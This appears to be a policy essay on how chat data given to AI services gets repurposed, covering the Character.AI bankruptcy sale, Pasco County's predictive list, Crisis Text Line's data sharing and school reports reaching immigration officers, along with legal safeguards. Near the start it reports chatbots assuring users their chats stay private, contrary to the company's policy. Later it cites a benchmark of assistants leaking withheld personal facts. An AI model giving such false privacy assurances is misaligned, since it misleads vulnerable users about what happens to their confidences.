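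Users had received very different assurances about privacy, depending on where they looked.

| Where the assurance appeared | What it was |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer when a user asked if chats were private | It would share nothing without the user's explicit permission |
| A "therapist" chatbot that two consumer groups tested | "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" |
| The privacy policy, on selling data | "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" |
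| The privacy policy, on a sale of the company | The company may transfer personal information |

The first and last rows come from a court filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department's office for bankruptcy cases. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes that filing. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the filing by state attorneys general that contains the therapist's promise. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) gives the line about monetary consideration.

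The company argued its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The two lines of the policy are consistent if selling a whole business doesn't count as selling its data, but few users would read them that way. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer. A chatbot's promise isn't a carefully considered legal statement, because the model generates it without information about the company's plans. But a worried teenager is far more likely to ask the chatbot than to read the policy, so the company should have stopped its chatbots from making that promise.

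### What the ombudsman and the states could do

Under US law, a bankrupt company whose privacy policy bars it from giving personal information to outsiders can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves the sale after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman. Congress added the ombudsman in 2005, after the failed toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell a customer list it had promised never to share. The ombudsman advises the judge on what consumers stand to lose and on less harmful alternatives, but can't block a sale.

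The US Trustee and a coalition of states asked for an ombudsman in October. Judge Brendan Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider one. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that he later ordered the appointment. The US Trustee chose the privacy expert Lucy Thomson on 18 November, which left her 19 days to review the data of 21 million accounts before the hearing on the sale.

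By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, arguing that state law barred it, particularly for sensitive chats and chats that users had written as minors. Duncan (2026) writes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the buyer would have no duty to honour deletion requests. Sydney Saubestre of CDT told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old policy, though it could change its practices if users consented. Both views may be right, since consumer protection law can bind a buyer even when its contract doesn't. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy law. But users would then depend on a regulator to act after the buyer had their chats.

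The court appointed an ombudsman and the states won a hearing, so a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, went too far in describing bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". But a smaller company's bankruptcy might not attract 42 attorneys general.

### The outcome of the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, Character.ai announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney won a $20 million licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, but the licence excludes the chat histories. Both deals need approval from Judge Shannon, who scheduled the hearing for 7 and 8 December.

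Character.AI disputed that the deal was a sale to a data buyer. It said that the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no under-18 user's account or associated data would move. Leaving out minors' accounts is a major improvement on the original terms, but many chats that children wrote may still be transferred. A user who was 15 in 2023 is an adult now, and her account may still contain everything she wrote at 15. The states' wording would cover those chats, but the company's refers only to "under-18 users". Children who registered with a false date of birth would also count as adults.

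Continuity is a good reason to transfer people's chats only if they still use the app. Smalley reports 12 million monthly users worldwide, so even if all of them were American, at least nine million of the 21 million US accounts would be idle in a typical month.

Deleting chats also wouldn't remove what the AI models have learned from them. Jones points out that models can retain personal information from their training data, and people can sometimes recover it. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered companies to destroy models, including one in 2022 over data from children under 13 on a weight-loss app. That remedy might leave little of the platform to sell, which would hurt creditors, possibly including families with claims against the company. Character.AI told its buyer that it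 had kept records of where each model's training data came from, so the court could at least have someone check those records before deciding.

### Pasco County's list of likely offenders

In November 2020 the *Tampa Bay Times* reported that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a secret list of 420 schoolchildren who it thought could turn to crime. The reporters, Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi, found the method in the office's intelligence manual. The office combined school rosters with data on grades, attendance and discipline, and with state records of children who had witnessed or suffered violence at home. It treated a D or an F, or a history of abuse, as a sign that a child might turn to crime.

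Schools had collected the grades and attendance figures to teach students and find those who needed help. The sheriff's office used them to predict crime, without telling the children or their parents. It said it used the list to offer mentoring and other support. Some children may have benefited, but a school could have offered the same help without giving the police a list of suspects. The superintendent said he hadn't known about this use of the data.

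The district had given the sheriff's office access under an agreement, but the agreement didn't stop deputies from using the records for purposes other than the schools'. FERPA's limits on passing records on didn't prevent the list either. The US Department of Education opened an investigation in April 2021, and the district restricted the sheriff's access soon afterwards. An AI system's self-harm alert could easily become an entry on such a list if the school shared it with a deputy.

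### Crisis Text Line and its spin-off

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. In January 2022 Alexandra Levine reported in *Politico* that the nonprofit had shared data from those conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had founded in 2018. Loris used what it learned from the data to develop customer service software. The nonprofit owned part of Loris and could profit from its success.

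People had texted to get through a crisis, and the nonprofit's own leaders decided to also use the conversations to improve a commercial product. They relied on removing identifying details and getting consent through the terms of service. Both safeguards were weak, since a long conversation can identify its writer and a person thinking about suicide won't study terms of service. The nonprofit argued that the data was anonymous and that the venture would help pay for a free service. *Politico* didn't report that anyone had been identified, so the harm was mainly to trust. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within days and asked Loris to delete the data.

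If an outside company had asked to buy the conversations, someone at the nonprofit would probably have refused. But the same people had an interest in both organisations, so nobody independent had to agree.

### From student monitoring to immigration enforcement

Schools bought software to keep students safe, and some teachers have reported in CDT's surveys that immigration authorities contacted students because of what it flagged. As with CDT's figures on police contact, the answers don't measure how many students this happens to. They also can't show who passed the information on.

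In an older case, a school police officer wrote a report in 2016 about a failed attempt to start a fight at East Boston High School. The report went to a police intelligence centre, and immigration officers could use the centre's information. The government used the report in a case against one of the students, who was deported in 2018. The advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Rights later obtained records showing that Boston's schools had shared more than 100 such reports with the centre.

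The officer wrote the report to keep order at school, but immigration authorities used it for deportation. The limit on sharing reports further did not prevent this. FERPA may not have protected the report, because a school police officer wrote it. An alert from monitoring software could reach immigration authorities the same way if a police officer is the first person at the school to receive it, and the alert could include a student's words about where her parents were born.

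### Other ways a purpose can change

A sale can also expose employees' data. Smalley reports that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, which it wanted for training AI models. If an employer has exported its staff's AI chats to an archive, buyers could want that archive too if the employer goes bankrupt.

A company can start using chats for a new purpose even if it hasn't been sold. The law firm FKKS quotes a lawsuit in which Kentucky accuses Character Technologies of "retroactively repurposing user data" to improve its model. Meta made a public change in December 2025, when it began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see, though it said it would not use topics such as health or sexual orientation for ads. If a change applies only to future chats, users can take it into account when deciding what to write,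 which they can't do for chats they have already had. A new owner can also drop protections that the previous owner adopted voluntarily. The states raised this risk about Character.AI's limits on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026).

Courts can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves, because *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing it over copyright. OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats after that September. The court later ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, even though most of the people who wrote them had no part in the dispute.

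A recipient can also pass a report on to someone with a different purpose, as happened in Boston. Within a school, a counsellor may tell the principal about a student's drinking so that he can arrange cover for a lesson, and the principal may then suspend the student.

An AI assistant's memory can move information to another setting without anyone deciding to send it. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past chats when it answers. Suppose the insurance account manager who mentioned her drinking asks the company's assistant two months later to draft a self-assessment for her manager. If the assistant draws on the earlier chat, it may write that her work suffered because of alcohol, and she may not remove the sentence if she is in a hurry.

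Mireshghallah and colleagues measured this kind of leak in *CIMemories* (2025). They gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 facts each, and set tasks for which some facts were necessary and others inappropriate. Some models revealed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% for a single task but rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks, because each task was another chance to reveal something. Newer models may do better, but people use assistants for far more than 40 tasks. Assistants should therefore keep a separate memory for each setting, and leave health information out of work documents unless the user asks for it.

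### Deleting early and storing reports separately

A company can't sell, repurpose or hand over a chat it no longer has. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance each year that a sale, a new policy or a court order changes how a company uses its stored chats. The chance that this happens to a particular chat within T years is

1 − 0.95ᵀ

The risk is about 0.4% for a chat kept for 30 days, 10% for one kept for two years, and 30% for one kept for seven. Anthropic may keep flagged text for two years and its scores for seven. Cutting retention from seven years to two would alone remove two-thirds of the risk.

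Deletion also has drawbacks. A user needs the text of a chat to contest a wrong flag, and a bereaved family may need it to show that a chatbot encouraged a suicide. A company that deletes everything quickly also destroys evidence of its own mistakes. It would be sensible to delete dismissed flags and their scores once the time for an appeal has passed, and to keep the chats behind actual reports longer, under restricted access. Users should be able to download a copy before the company deletes anything. Deletion doesn't remove copies that recipients already hold, and a court can order a company to suspend it.

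If a company stores reports in a safety database separate from ordinary chats, staff who improve the product have no reason to open it, and a court that approves the sale of an app can more easily exclude its risk scores. Separation works best if the safety database uses codes instead of names and another team holds the key that matches them. But a buyer that acquires both databases and the key can link the reports to people's names and chats again, and a warrant can cover all three.

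### Contracts and access logs

Schools, clinics and employers can use a contract to limit what a vendor or another recipient does with a report. The contract should include the deletion date and the ban on other uses recommended for school contracts. It should also forbid passing the report on without written permission, and require the vendor to return or delete the data if the vendor is sold or goes bankrupt. Without that last requirement, a bankrupt vendor may list students' chats among its assets.

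Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If a vendor misuses a student's chat, the school may prefer not to sue a company whose software it still needs, and the student may have no right to sue. A contract could solve this by giving students and employees the right to enforce the clause limiting how their chats are used. A contract can't cancel a valid court order, but it can require the vendor to tell the school about any order and to challenge demands that are too broad.

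Access logs help an organisation notice when a recipient starts doing something new. They show the difference between a deputy opening one student's file after a threat and a deputy downloading a whole school's records. But somebody has to read the log, and it can't show what happens to a copy after a recipient saves it.

### Purpose limitation in European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it in a way that is incompatible with them. A new purpose can be legal, but unless the person has consented or a law provides for the new use, the organisation has to consider five factors to decide whether it is compatible with the original purposes. The table applies these factors to a chat about suicide that a company wants to reuse.

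| Factor | To correct the self-harm classifier | To develop customer-service software |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both concern safety | Weak |
| Setting, and relationship with the user | A user who knows about the flags may expect it | A person in crisis wouldn't expect it |
| Kind of data | Health data, so very sensitive | The same |
| Consequences for the user | Fewer wrong reports | No benefit, and some risk of identification |
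| Safeguards | Names removed, few staff, early deletion | Names removed, but another company holds the text |

The classifier probably passes the test, and the customer-service software probably fails it. The company would also need a separate legal ground, such as explicit consent, to use any health data. The test resembles contextual integrity because it depends on the setting and the relationship as well as the type of information, but a regulator can fine a company that breaks the GDPR up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

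Under the GDPR, an organisation judges for itself whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, so one that wants the new use will tend to decide that it is, until a regulator disagrees. Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, which gives companies a reason to call data anonymous when it isn't. European police forces follow a separate directive, which lets them reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if a law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. Most Americans who confide in a chatbot have no equivalent protection, although the FTC warned in 2024 that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow new uses of old data could be unfair or deceptive.

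### The rule for addiction treatment records

An American law, 42 U.S.C. 290dd-2, limits how people may use addiction treatment records even after receiving them. Without the patient's consent or a court order, nobody may use the records against the patient in a criminal, civil or administrative proceeding, and police may not use them to investigate the patient or apply for a warrant. Congress wanted people who use illegal drugs to seek treatment, and they might not if what they told a counsellor could be used to convict them.

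The protection has exceptions. A programme may report a crime that a patient commits on its premises or against its staff, and may make an initial report of suspected child abuse. Under the federal regulations, a judge can let prosecutors use records against a patient only if the crime is extremely serious, such as homicide or armed robbery, and the records are likely to have substantial value. Other ways of getting the information must also be unavailable or ineffective, and the public interest must outweigh the harm to the patient and to treatment services.

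In 2020 Congress loosened the law so that, with a patient's single consent, clinics and insurers can share the records for treatment, payment and their own operations much as they share other health information. It kept the ban on using the records against the patient. This is a useful model for AI reports because it lets information reach someone who can help and makes sharing it much less dangerous. A similar rule for referrals would have let deputies visit the Florida woman charged over her messages to Claude, but prosecutors would have needed either other evidence or a judge's permission to use the messages against her. The drawback is that some guilty people would escape punishment.

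The existing law wouldn't protect the account manager, or almost anyone else who confides in a chatbot. It covers only programmes that receive some form of federal assistance and that provide addiction treatment or present themselves as doing so. The law would protect the record if she told a counsellor at such a programme about her drinking, but not if she typed the same sentence into the company's assistant.

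### Which safeguard would have stopped each case

No single measure would have worked in all four cases, because a different party changed the purpose in each.

| Case | Safeguard most likely to have stopped it | What it would not have solved |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No transfer of a user's chats without her agreement | Models already trained on the chats |
| Pasco County | Access to one student's record at a time, for a stated reason | State child-welfare records from another source |
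| Crisis Text Line | Purpose limitation, with the decision in independent hands | How to pay for the service |
| Immigration enforcement | A legal ban on using school reports against students or their families | Information that officers get elsewhere |

Deleting chats early would have left Character.AI with fewer to sell, but many users want to continue stories they began years ago. Asking each user for consent is better, and Saubestre recommends it. The judge could still require the buyer to take only the accounts of people who agree, and require Character.AI to delete the risk scores. Many people would never answer, so the buyer would get fewer accounts and probably pay less.

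In Pasco County, a stricter contract would have helped only if the district had checked that the sheriff's office followed it. Technical limits would have been more reliable. If deputies had been able to open a record only for a named student and a current case, they couldn't have compared thousands of children.

Crisis Text Line could have asked people outside both organisations, including some who had used the service, whether the new purpose was compatible with the old one. They might have approved using the chats for research on suicide prevention but not for customer service. A promise in the nonprofit's policy would have been a weaker protection, because its leaders could have rewritten it.

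The immigration cases are the hardest to prevent by contract, because a federal agency can demand records. Immigration officers can issue administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval, but they need a court to enforce one if a school refuses. A district can therefore have its lawyer review each demand before staff hand anything over. Until legislators pass a ban, the district can also send alerts about self-harm to a counsellor instead of a police officer, leave immigration status out of those alerts, and delete the flagged text after dealing with the case.
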